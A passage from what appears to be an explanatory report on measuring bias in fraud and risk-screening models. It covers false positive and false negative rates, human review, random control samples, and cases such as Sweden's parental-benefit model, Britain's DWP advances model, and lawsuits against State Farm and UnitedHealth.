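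Pollanen then built a test system from American census records of 30,162 people. It counted how many of 15 attributes each person had, such as being self-employed, working long hours or having been born abroad. The records contain no real suspects, so every alert counted as false. Asian and Pacific Islander men had the most attributes, 3.68 on average, about 2.5 times as many as Black women, who had the fewest at 1.49.

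| Matches needed for an alert | Asian and Pacific Islander men with an alert | Black women with an alert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.6% | 16.9% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 51.3% | 5.9% | 8.7 |
| 5 | 34.3% | 2.2% | 15.5 |
| 6 | 19.5% | 0.6% | 30.3 |
| 7 | 7.7% | 0.1% | 107.1 |

The ratio roughly doubles with each extra match, because each further match is less likely for people who have fewer to begin with. The ratio at seven matches is fragile, however, because the rate for Black women corresponds to only one of the 1,399 in the data. A second alert would have halved the ratio to about 54.

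The table also shows why a ratio can mislead on its own. Raising the threshold from three matches to seven cut false alerts in both groups, and the difference between them shrank from 53 percentage points to 8. An agency should report both the ratio and the difference, because the ratio alone would make it look as if the change had made matters much worse, and the difference alone would hide how heavily the remaining false alerts fall on one group.

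These figures don't measure discrimination in any real system. Pollanen chose the attributes, several of which are signs of prosperity, such as a high income or a graduate degree. A different list would have put another group at the top. Without real suspects, the test also can't measure how much fraud or crime a higher threshold would miss. But in real screening too, the ratio grows steeply when one group has more chance matches than another.

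### Which measure suits which kind of screening

Since no model can equalise everything, an organisation has to decide which gap matters most. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a free auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, recommend comparing false positive rates or false discovery rates where a flag can hurt people. Where a flag mostly helps them, they recommend comparing false negative rates or false omission rates (the share of unflagged people who have the condition). The City of Amsterdam, in *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), also starts from the expected harm.

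Even the two measures recommended for the same kind of screening can disagree, as they do for the bank.

| Measure | Recommended for | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Punitive screening | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| False discovery rate | Punitive screening | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | Assistive screening | 40% | 40% |
| False omission rate | Assistive screening | 0.85% | 0.41% |

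For punitive screening, the false positive rate is the better choice because it is an honest person's risk of being penalized. Chouldechova showed that if a flag adds a fixed penalty, the difference between two groups in the average penalty for innocent people is that penalty multiplied by the gap in their false positive rates. If each flag delayed an account by 30 days, honest applicants would be delayed by an average of 1.5 days in group A and 0.7 days in group B. The equal false discovery rates would not reveal this difference. Chouldechova suggests that letting precision differ may be the best compromise in some cases, but her analysis covers only flags that lead to penalties.

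For assistive screening, the false negative rate directly measures how likely a sick person is to miss out on help. The false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who are sick, is higher in a sicker group even when the model misses the same share of sick people in each group. Saleiro and colleagues trace equalising false negative rates alone to Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who called it "equal opportunity" and proposed it for cases where being flagged is an advantage.

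Equalising false negative rates can leave more patients in need without help when calls are scarce. With one threshold, the healthier group usually has the higher false negative rate, so equalising the rates means moving calls from the sicker group to the healthier one. If the patients who lose a call have a 30% chance of needing it and those who gain one have a 20% chance, then for every ten calls moved, one fewer patient in need gets a call on average.

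Corbett-Davies and Goel wouldn't require any of these measures, and would focus instead on better risk estimates and an open debate about trade-offs. Kleinberg and colleagues don't take a side. The two approaches are easier to combine than they may seem, because an organisation can investigate a gap in the measure that matches the harm without committing itself to a particular remedy. If random checks confirm that the base rates differ and that people with equal scores carry equal risk in both groups, the organisation still has to decide how much extra burden it may place on honest people in the group with the higher base rate. If the checks don't confirm this, the organisation may be holding the groups to different standards even though it uses a single threshold.

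## What happens after a flag: human review in benefits, insurance and hospitals

When a benefit agency's model flags a claim, the claim leaves the ordinary queue and waits for a caseworker. The caseworker may ask for bank statements or a tenancy agreement before paying, reducing or refusing the claim. A claimant who disagrees can appeal. The gap in error rates between groups can shrink or grow at each step, so the model's false positive rates alone don't show who is wrongly refused.

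For an honest person, the chance of a wrong refusal that lasts is:

lasting wrong refusals = false positive rate × share whom reviewers don't clear × share who don't win on appeal

In an invented example, two groups each have 10,000 honest claimants. The model wrongly flags 5% of group A (500 people) and 10% of group B (1,000 people). How many of these people are then wrongly refused depends on how often reviewers clear them.

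| Share of honest flagged people whom reviewers clear | Wrongly refused in group A | Wrongly refused in group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in both groups | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 60% in A, 80% in B | 200 | 200 | 1 |
| 90% in A, 70% in B | 50 | 300 | 6 |

If reviewers clear honest people at the same rate in both groups, they spare most of them, but the ratio between the groups stays at 2 to 1. Review narrows the gap only if reviewers clear honest people in group B more often, for instance because the model keeps flagging them for a harmless reason that any caseworker would recognise. If members of group B find it harder to produce the right documents, review widens the gap.

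Appeals can also widen the gap between groups. Suppose reviewers clear 80% of the wrongly flagged people in each group, which leaves 100 people wrongly refused in group A and 200 in group B. If 40% of those in group A and 20% of those in group B then win on appeal, 60 people in group A and 160 in group B are still without their money, a ratio of 2.7 to 1, up from 2 to 1. Deadlines and paperwork can easily produce such a difference in success rates. Some Dutch students lost their grants because they missed the six-week limit for objecting, and the IRS disallows a tax credit if the taxpayer never answers its letters.

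### The defence that a human always decides

Organisations, including the British and Swedish benefit agencies, often answer criticism of a model by pointing out that it only recommends and a person decides. This defence has some merit, because a caseworker can do things the model cannot, such as phone the claimant, read a landlord's letter, or notice that the system has recorded someone's income twice.

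Some of the best evidence that human reviewers can catch a model's errors comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide which reports of maltreatment to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They evidently used what they knew about the case as well as the score.

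However, that fault produced errors that didn't fit the rest of the file. A model that consistently overrates one group may be harder to catch, because its scores will look normal to staff who have seen the same pattern in years of cases.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people are generally bad at judging the quality of a model's output and at deciding when to override it. Automation can also weaken their sense of responsibility for the result. On this view, requiring a human to approve every decision can reassure the public without protecting anyone.

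### Deferring to the score and overriding it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a model despite having information that shows it is wrong. The opposite is algorithm aversion, when people disregard a model that is more accurate than they are, often after seeing it make a mistake. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites studies in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and a caseworker with a long queue of flagged claims usually faces both.

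The gap in a model's error rates would carry over fully into decisions if reviewers always followed the model, but in experiments people do not always do so. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in judicial decisions, describes a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. It also describes a court experiment with the Public Safety Assessment, an American risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Judges who received its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but their false positive and false negative rates for reoffending did not differ significantly from those of a control group. Judges would have made many of the same decisions without the score, so the 70% agreement rate does not show how many decisions it changed.

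People who override a risk score can introduce a new disparity between groups. Researchers test for this by comparing people from different groups who have the same score. A bail reform in Kentucky set a recommended default based on each defendant's risk score. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes evidence that judges more often replaced the default with harsher bond conditions for Black defendants than for otherwise comparable White defendants. *Man and machine* reports a similar result for sentencing, where race, age, marital status and employment all predicted when judges departed from the algorithm's advice, and Black defendants tended to get longer sentences.

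*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites three studies in which judges were harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score, so introducing the score made racial disparities in detention worse. Part of the difference in treatment could be justified, since a judge may know something relevant that the score leaves out, but the same pattern has appeared in several places.

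In a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw an algorithm's score predicted more accurately than a control group but less accurately than the algorithm alone. False positive rates fell for both Black and White defendants, but the score introduced a new disparity because it affected the two groups differently when defendants were high-risk.

Findings about judges may not apply to benefit caseworkers, and the court evidence is uneven. *Man and machine* notes that assessors found a serious risk of bias in more than half of one set of studies. The closest evidence from benefits comes from the Dutch student-grant system, where staff widened the gap between students with a non-European background and students of Dutch origin when they chose whom to visit.

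Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, argues that fraud examiners rely too much on risk scores and look for the kinds of fraud they already know. The article doesn't measure either habit, but the second could easily affect groups differently, because an examiner who has mostly caught one type of claimant will recognise that type again.

### Why a refusal does not prove that the flag was right

Agencies often judge a model by how many of its flags end in a refusal. This is a weak check if the reviewer knows that the model flagged the case, because the flag can make an ordinary problem, such as a missing document, look like evidence of fraud. Reviewers also have more reason to fear clearing a fraudulent claim than refusing an honest one. If the fraud is discovered, a supervisor may ask why they cleared the claim, whereas an honest person who is refused may not challenge the decision.

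The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose a model flags 1,000 claims in each of two groups, and 100 of them are fraudulent in group A but only 50 in group B. Reviewers refuse every fraudulent claim. They also refuse 5% of the honest claims in group A (45 claims) and 10% in group B (95 claims) because the paperwork is incomplete.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
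| Fraudulent claims refused | 100 | 50 |
| Honest claims refused | 45 | 95 |
| Precision by the agency's records | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| True precision | 10% | 5% |

The flags are half as reliable for group B, but the reviewers' errors hide the difference. The agency would therefore report equal precision and conclude that its flags were equally reliable for both groups. The precision figures for the British advances model have the same weakness.

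An agency can measure how much a flag influences its reviewers by taking a sample of flagged files and randomly assigning each to a reviewer who sees the flag or to one who doesn't. If 20% of the files end in refusal when reviewers see the flag and 12% when they don't, seeing the flag raises the refusal rate by 8 percentage points. Mixing in unflagged files keeps reviewers who don't see the flag from assuming that every file was flagged. Comparing the effect across groups would show whether a flag counts more heavily against some people than others. The test doesn't show which decisions were correct, because reviewers who don't see the flag also make mistakes.

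### The cost of being investigated

An investigation can harm claimants even when it clears them. They may go weeks without money, take time off work for an interview, or borrow to pay the rent. An agency that counts only final decisions will record these cases as successes of human review.

The false positive rate counts people who are later cleared, but it ignores how long each check takes, whether five minutes or five months. Multiplying the rate by the average delay for honest people who are flagged gives the average delay across all honest people screened. If the false positive rate is twice as high in group B as in group A, and the checks take an average of 45 days instead of 30, the average delay for honest people is three times as long in group B.

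### How insurers score and refer claims

In property insurance, scoring usually begins when a policyholder reports a loss. A model or set of rules scores the claim using details such as the type and size of the loss, how recently the policy began, and earlier claims. Low-scoring claims can go straight to payment. Others go to an adjuster, who may ask for receipts, repair estimates or an inspection. The most suspicious go to the insurer's fraud investigators, often called a special investigation unit, who may interview the policyholder and seek outside records before recommending that the insurer pay or refuse the claim.

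Screening that delays a claim is punitive even when the insurer eventually pays in full, because the policyholder has to live with the damage in the meantime, and a leaking roof gets worse. Some honest people may also give up on their claims, which saves the insurer money and leaves no wrongful refusal in its records.

Few outsiders have seen insurers' claim-screening systems at work. The most detailed public dispute about one in the United States is *Huskey v. State Farm*, a proposed class action filed in December 2022 against the country's largest home insurer. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023), State Farm handles about 24,000 claims a day and uses algorithms to separate "high touch" claims, which might be fraudulent or complex, from "low touch" and "no touch" ones. The plaintiffs allege that the algorithms subject Black homeowners' claims to more scrutiny because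 they rely on inputs that correlate with race or on biased past data. Nobody has published a test of the company's tools.

### The evidence against State Farm

The plaintiffs rely mainly on a 2021 survey by the polling company YouGov of 648 White and 151 Black homeowners with State Farm policies in six Midwestern states.

| | White respondents | Black respondents | Probability of such a gap by chance, according to the complaint |
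|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Under 5% |
| Asked for additional material | 46% | 64% | Under 1% |
| Three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Under 10% |

The gap in paperwork is the most convincing of these results. Assuming the respondents are a simple random sample, the true gap is probably between about 9 and 27 percentage points. The gap in payment within a month could be as small as one point. The result on interactions, as the complaint reports it, is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and its categories overlap, since "one-to-three" and "three or more" both include three.

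The complaint also describes a storm in March 2022 that tore the roof membrane off four attached townhouses in Evanston, Illinois. Riian Wynn, who is Black, and a White neighbour both had State Farm policies and claimed on the same day. Wynn says that State Farm asked her for documents, estimates and inspections that it did not require from her neighbour. She says her claim took more than eight months, about three months longer than her neighbour's, and at least 50 interactions with staff, while her home suffered further damage. The other plaintiff, Jacqueline Huskey, waited nearly four months after a hailstorm for a decision that covered only the repairs inside her home.

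The two townhouses are a much better comparison than most individual stories offer, but one pair can't establish a pattern. The survey can't show what caused the differences it found between the groups. The complaint does not say whether the analysis accounted for the size of the claim, the type of damage or the age of the house. Even if those were equal, an adjuster could have caused the extra requests without an algorithm being involved. Nobody can calculate a false positive rate for either group from the survey, because nobody has published which claims were flagged or established which were honest.

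State Farm (2023) made several of these points when it asked the court to dismiss the case. It called the survey's cut-offs arbitrary, said there was no sign of controls, and objected that the plaintiffs had not identified an algorithm or shown that one had affected their claims. It also argued that the suit would interfere with state regulation of insurance. On the day of the original filing, the company told Courthouse News that the suit did not reflect its values and that it was committed to treating all customers fairly.

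In September 2023, Judge Virginia Kendall dismissed two of the three Fair Housing Act discrimination claims against State Farm and let the third proceed, which concerns discrimination in services connected with the sale of a home. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2023) explains that the plaintiffs needed to show only a "plausible" disparity at that stage, not an "airtight" one, and that the court had to accept their factual allegations as true. The court therefore did not decide whether State Farm's system is biased.

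The parties then spent years arguing over what the system was. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge wrote in February 2024 that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". He told the parties to identify the tools first and left statistics on the whole class of claims for a later phase. Those statistics would be far more informative than the survey because they could link each claim's handling to its outcome.

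In the latest published ruling, in January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois granted State Farm a protective order and largely denied the plaintiffs' request to force the insurer to disclose more (*Notification of Docket Entry*, 2025). The court granted the order without prejudice, so the plaintiffs can raise the matter again. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in February 2026.

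In October 2025, other homeowners brought a similar case in Alabama, also alleging discriminatory algorithms and unfair delays (Romero, 2025, *State Farm hit with lawsuit as policyholders claim AI-driven discrimination*).

### Medicare Advantage and wrongful denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families allege that UnitedHealth used a tool called nH Predict to cut off care they needed after leaving hospital, such as nursing home stays.

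The defence that a human decides is central to this case. The plan documents said that clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth broke this promise by relying on the tool (Chipman and Graham, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, 2026). The court held that federal law barred several claims but allowed the contract claims to continue (Midpage's summary, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, 2025).

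In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. These records could matter more than a clinician's signature on each denial, because a clinician under pressure to match the tool's prediction is not an independent check on it.

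Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026) quotes the best-known figure in the dispute, the plaintiffs' allegation that UnitedHealth knew the model "has a 90% error rate". The complaint bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. If that share is right, it is a serious sign of wrongful denials, but it is not the error rate for all denials. Suppose an insurer denies care to 1,000 patients, 10 of them appeal and 9 win. Nine of the appealed denials were wrong and one was right, but the appeals don't show how many of the other 990 were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

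The figure also does not show a gap between groups. A plan could wrongly deny care equally often to patients of every race and income, and the contract claims could succeed without any comparison of groups.

Counting successful appeals by group could make the less harmed group look like the more harmed one. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 200 patients in each of two groups. If 20% of these patients in group A and 5% in group B appeal, and 90% of the appeals in each group succeed, the insurer reverses 36 denials in group A and 9 in group B. An auditor who counted reversals would find four times as many errors in group A, although the insurer made the same number in both groups and more patients in group B went without care. To find a real gap in wrongful denials, doctors independent of the insurer would have to review a sample of denials from each group, including those that nobody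 appealed.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has not yet decided whether the tool caused wrongful denials. On 1 September 2026 it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). The plaintiffs had objected that the amendment came more than a year late. It would add a defence based on the rule that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

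### When an alert reaches a doctor or nurse

In a hospital, a flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it. The share of sick patients who get help through the model is therefore:

share helped = (1 − false negative rate) × share of correct alerts that staff act on

Suppose a model flags 60 of 100 patients with sepsis in each of two groups. If staff act on 90% of the alerts in one group and 70% in the other, 54 patients in the first group and 42 in the second get help because of an alert. An audit of the model alone would miss this gap, because the model flagged the same share of sepsis patients in both groups.

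Staff could respond unequally without meaning to. A nurse who checks an alert with a fingertip oximeter may be falsely reassured when the patient has dark skin, because the device tends to read too high. A patient who needs an interpreter may not be able to describe the symptoms that would confirm the alert. Responses may also differ between hospitals, because people who hear more false alarms may well become slower to respond to real ones. In the study of the Epic sepsis model, staff at Michigan would have seen nearly seven false alerts for each correct one at the common setting, compared with about three in Oregon.

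Doctors can also narrow a gap, but in the care-management programme that selected patients by predicted cost, they corrected only a small part of the model's error.

A model's wrong answers can also mislead clinicians. In a 2020 experiment by Kiani and colleagues, pathologists used a model to help distinguish two types of liver cancer, and its mistakes made their judgements less accurate. If a model is wrong more often for one group of patients, clinicians who defer to it would misdiagnose that group more often too.

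A hospital can look for unequal responses by comparing how quickly staff treat patients from different groups after similar alerts. It also needs to record what staff were already doing, because a doctor who does not act on a sepsis alert may have missed the illness or may have started antibiotics an hour before it appeared.

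## Estimating error rates when most cases are never checked

An agency that investigates only the claims its model flags doesn't learn whether the rest, usually the vast majority, were fraudulent. This is known as the selective labels problem. The agency can still report the model's precision for each group and, if it counts everyone it scores, each group's flag rate. It can't report a false negative rate, because it doesn't know how much fraud the model missed. Strictly speaking, it can't report a false positive rate either, because it doesn't know how many honest people each group contains.

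Staff check a random control sample of cases, whatever their scores. The agency uses the results to estimate what it would have found if it had checked every case.

### From a sample to an error rate

The calculation has four steps:

1. Count everyone the model scored in each group, and everyone it flagged.
2. Check the flagged cases to get the true positives and false positives.
3. Check a random sample of the unflagged cases in each group. Multiply the share that have the condition by the number of unflagged cases to estimate the false negatives. The other unflagged cases are true negatives.
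4. Work out the false positive and false negative rates from the four counts, and compare them across groups.

In an invented example, a model scores 10,000 people in one group and flags 500, of whom 100 turn out to be committing fraud. Staff also check 400 of the 9,500 unflagged people at random and find 8 frauds, or 2%. Applying that rate to all 9,500 gives an estimated 190 missed frauds and 9,310 unflagged honest people. The estimated false negative rate is 190/290, or 66%, and the estimated false positive rate is 400/9,710, or 4.1%.

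Eight frauds is a small number on which to base an estimate. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0% to 3.9%, which puts the false negative rate between 49% and 79%. The false positive rate hardly moves, staying between 4.1% and 4.2%. Two formulas show why:

FPR = flag rate × (1 − precision) / (1 − base rate)

FNR = 1 − (flag rate × precision / base rate)

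When fraud is rare, 1 − base rate is close to 1, so a rough idea of the base rate is enough to estimate the false positive rate well. The false negative rate is harder to estimate because its denominator is the base rate itself. If the agency in this example had no control sample and knew only that between 1% and 10% of people commit fraud, its false positive rate would be between 4.0% and 4.4%, but its false negative rate could be anything from 0% to 90%.

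The sample can also come from all cases, flagged or not. It then estimates the base rate directly, and the number of missed cases is the estimated total minus those the model caught. Either way, staff have to check the sampled cases as thoroughly as the flagged ones, ideally without knowing which are which. If they check the sampled cases less thoroughly, they will find less of the fraud there, and the model will look better than it is.

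### Sweden's parental-benefit model

Sweden pays parents who stay home from work to look after a sick child. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency began using machine learning to score applicants in 2013, and a high enough score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

For three years, the agency refused to give journalists the results of these investigations, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The journalists got them from ISF, the independent body that supervises the agency, which still had the data after examining the model for a 2018 report. ISF had concluded in that report that the model did not treat people equally, but the agency rejected that conclusion.

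The Swedish data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, out of 977,730 applications, and recorded whether each investigated application contained a mistake. The model had chosen 5,082 of these cases, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The journalists could use these outcomes to measure the model's errors, but they couldn't see which inputs caused them because they didn't have the model. In Rotterdam, they had a working model but no outcomes.

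Lighthouse Reports used the random sample to estimate how large each group was and how often its members made mistakes. Men were 43.94% of the sample, so it estimated that about 429,600 of the 977,730 applicants were men and the other 548,100 were women. It multiplied each figure by the share of sampled men or women with mistakes to estimate the number of applications with mistakes in each group, then subtracted those the model had caught to estimate how many it had missed.

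| Groups compared | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | Over 1.5 | Over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | Almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.31 | Over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 2.97 | Over 3 | 1.09 |

(Foreign background means that a person, or both of their parents, were born abroad.)

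The result for women is the clearest sign that the model is faulty. Women in the random sample made no more mistakes than men, so a difference in base rates can't explain why the model flagged women more often. Its flags were also correct slightly less often for women.

The other three comparisons are more ambiguous because the group with more wrong flags also had higher precision. A flag on someone with a foreign background was more likely to be correct than one on someone with a Swedish background. An agency that judged its model by precision alone could conclude that the model was too lenient on people with a foreign background.

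Lower earners in the random sample must have made mistakes more often than higher earners, and this difference in base rates probably accounts for part of the gap. The model flagged lower earners 2.97 times as often as higher earners, and a smaller share of its flags on them were wrong. If both groups had made mistakes equally often, the ratio of their false positive rates would therefore have been below 2.97, but it was above 3.

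The risks behind these ratios are all small. The model flagged 0.52% of applications. If it flagged women 1.5 times as often as men, it flagged roughly 0.6% of women and 0.4% of men, and only some of those flags were wrong. A woman's extra risk of a wrongful investigation in any one year was therefore a fraction of a percentage point, although parents who applied in several years faced that risk each time.

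Missed mistakes were far more common. In a random sample the agency used to estimate fraud, 20.2% of applications included at least one day it should not have paid for. If that share held for all 977,730 applications, about 197,500 contained a mistake, and the 5,082 investigations could have caught at most 2.6% of them. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was more likely to miss mistakes by men, higher earners, graduates and people with a Swedish background. With so few investigations, though, it missed nearly all the mistakes in every group.

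### How firm the Swedish figures are

The random sample included about 460 men and 587 women. If a fifth of each group made mistakes, chance alone could produce a difference of about 5 percentage points between the groups. The finding that women made no more mistakes than men is therefore approximate. The ratio of false positive rates is less sensitive to this sampling error. If 25% of women and 20% of men had really made mistakes, the ratio would change by only about 7%, which follows from the first formula.

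Lighthouse Reports used bootstrapping to test whether the gaps could be due to chance. The journalists drew 10,000 new datasets from the original one, picking cases at random and allowing the same case to appear more than once. They recalculated the gaps in each dataset and counted how often each gap reversed direction. If a gap almost never reverses, chance is unlikely to explain it.

There is more doubt about what the investigations found. The 2017 data record mistakes regardless of intent, but the agency sent the people with the highest scores to investigators of suspected fraud. In its fraud estimates, the agency counted any application with two or more incorrect days as fraud, without examining intent. By that rule, almost a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent. With a cut-off of four days, the share would have been just over 6%. A random sample can be used to estimate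 how often people make mistakes, but it is little help in estimating fraud unless someone establishes intent.

The data also came in separate versions for sex, income, education, birthplace and background. The journalists couldn't link these versions, so they couldn't test, for instance, whether women with a foreign background fared worse than women overall or people with a foreign background overall.

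### The Swedish agency's own fairness check

After ISF's report, the agency designed a fairness procedure. The agency confirmed using it but would not release the results. Lighthouse Reports obtained a description of the procedure and applied it to the 2017 data.

The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model chose. A group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points between the two. Only a group that fails goes on to the second step, which compares its share of the flags with its share of the correct flags. A difference of more than 10 percentage points is a failure, and the agency's lawyers then decide whether the agency can use the model anyway.

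Only people with higher education failed the first step. Their share had halved, so the check picked out the group the model favoured. Every group passed the second step, so the agency would not have had to change anything.

Women passed easily because they made up 56% of the random sample and about 66% of the flags, a flag ratio of 1.5. Their share of the flags could have risen to 78% before men's share halved and triggered a failure. The model would then have been flagging women at 2.8 times the rate of men.

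The second step has a worse defect, because it can't protect small groups. Suppose a group receives 8% of the flags and every one of them is wrong. Its share of the correct flags is 0%, and the difference of 8 points is small enough to pass. Any group with less than 10% of the flags would pass, however many of its flags were wrong.

Comparing rates between groups would avoid both problems. The agency's tests use shares of a total, which depend on the group's size as well as on how the model treats it.

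### Why Sweden withdrew the model

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, seven months after the journalists published their findings. The agency stopped using the model during the inspection, and IMY closed the case in November 2025 because the risks had ceased. It did not rule on whether the model had discriminated.

The agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped using the model for a different reason, to assess whether it complied with the European Union's new AI rules. It had no plans to bring the model back, because it now receives absence data from employers and expects the data to be fairly accurate. An employer's record shows whether a parent was off work on the days claimed, which is more direct evidence about that parent than a risk score, which is mostly evidence about similar people.

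The model had been in use for about twelve years, but the public has seen outcome data from only one of them. The gaps may have grown or shrunk after 2017.

### Relative likelihoods and the four-fifths rule

Britain's DWP compares groups by relative likelihood, which is the percentage of one group that experiences an outcome divided by the percentage of a comparison group that does. If a model flags 3% of one group and 2% of the other, the relative likelihood is 1.5. DWP uses the largest group for comparison because its percentages are the most stable, though that group is not necessarily the best treated.

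A ratio based on few cases can be far from 1 by chance, so analysts give it a confidence interval. They calculate a 95% interval by a method that would capture the true ratio about 95 times in 100 if they repeated the whole exercise. The usual approximation is:

interval = ratio ÷ k to ratio × k, where k = exp(1.96 × √[(1 − p₁)/x₁ + (1 − p₂)/x₂])

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions, and x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of people who experienced the outcome. If the interval includes 1, the difference is not statistically significant.

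Precision may still differ between two groups when the confidence interval for its ratio includes 1. Suppose staff refuse 70 of the flagged requests in one group (19.4%) and 160 in the other (20%). The ratio of precision is 0.97, but the interval runs from about 0.75 to 1.25, so the model could be much less precise for either group. With ten times as many cases and the same percentages, the interval narrows to 0.90 to 1.05, which is good evidence that precision is similar.

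With enough cases, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. DWP therefore also applies the four-fifths rule, which began as a rough guide to discrimination in American hiring. A ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 (1 divided by 0.80) counts as "notable".

The rule's result depends on which outcome an analyst counts. If a model flags 4% of one group and 2% of another, the ratio of flag rates is 2, well outside the range. The ratio of unflagged rates is 96% to 98%, or about 0.98, which makes the groups look almost equal. For punitive screening, flags are the right outcome to count because they cause the harm.

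A model can also pass separate checks on flag rate and precision but fail on wrong flags per person. Suppose a group's flag rate is 1.24 times the comparison group's and its precision is 0.81 times as high. Neither ratio is notable by itself, but if 20% of the comparison group's flags are correct, the first group receives 1.30 times as many wrong flags per person.

### The British advances model

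In February 2024, an internal DWP analysis of the advances model found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that it had not done enough to understand the impact of machine learning (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*).

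The assessment that followed in July 2025 covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It could not compare ethnic groups because too few of the flagged claimants had answered DWP's equality questions, so it compared claimants by age, nationality, whether they claimed as a couple, and whether they reported an illness.

The first two columns of figures in the table are DWP's own. The third estimates how often the model wrongly flags each group, relative to the comparison group. It is the flag ratio multiplied by the share of the group's flags that are wrong, divided by the same share for the comparison group. This assumes that 20% of the comparison group's flags are correct.

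| Group | Comparison group | Flag rate | Precision | Wrong flags per person (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.58 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.40 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 3.09 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.29 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
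| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

DWP has not published the model's precision, so 20% is an informed guess. The department estimates that fraud and error affect at most £60 million, or 7.5%, of the £0.8 billion it pays in advances. It also reports that flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a control sample, which suggests precision of no more than about 22% if fraud makes up the same share of requests as of money paid. At 10% precision, the estimates for couples and people aged 55 to 65 would be 0.90 and 2.93, and the others would change less.

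The model performs worst for people aged 55 to 65. It flags them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those flags are little more than half as likely to be correct. Higher fraud among older claimants does not explain this well, because more fraud would normally raise precision. DWP accepted that the model was not working as well as it expected for claimants over 44.

For people aged 66 and over, the flag ratio was 49.24. DWP rightly urges caution here, since the group made only 0.1% of the requests. DWP keeps the scale of the model secret, but this ratio puts a limit on it. No group can have a flag rate above 100%, so the model must have flagged no more than about 2% of requests from people aged 35 to 44, and under 6% from any group below 66.

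Precision for non-UK nationals was nearly the same as for UK nationals, and the difference was not significant. DWP gave no confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how large a difference it could have missed. Even if precision is exactly equal, an honest non-UK national is more than twice as likely to face a check as an honest UK national. The National Audit Office was blunter than DWP, writing that the model was over-referring non-UK nationals and people aged 45 and above, who were then more likely to have to find extra evidence (National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*).

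### When both measures move in the same direction

DWP considers the outcome for a group good when its flag rate and precision are consistent, meaning that both are higher than in the comparison group or both are lower. It takes this as a sign that the model flags the group about as often as fraud occurs in it. By this standard, the outcomes for couples and for people who reported an illness were both good.

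The figures for couples show the problem with this. Suppose 10,000 single people and 10,000 couples ask for an advance. The model flags 2% of the single people, and 20% of those flags are correct.

| | Single claimants | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 166 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong flags | 160 | 158 |

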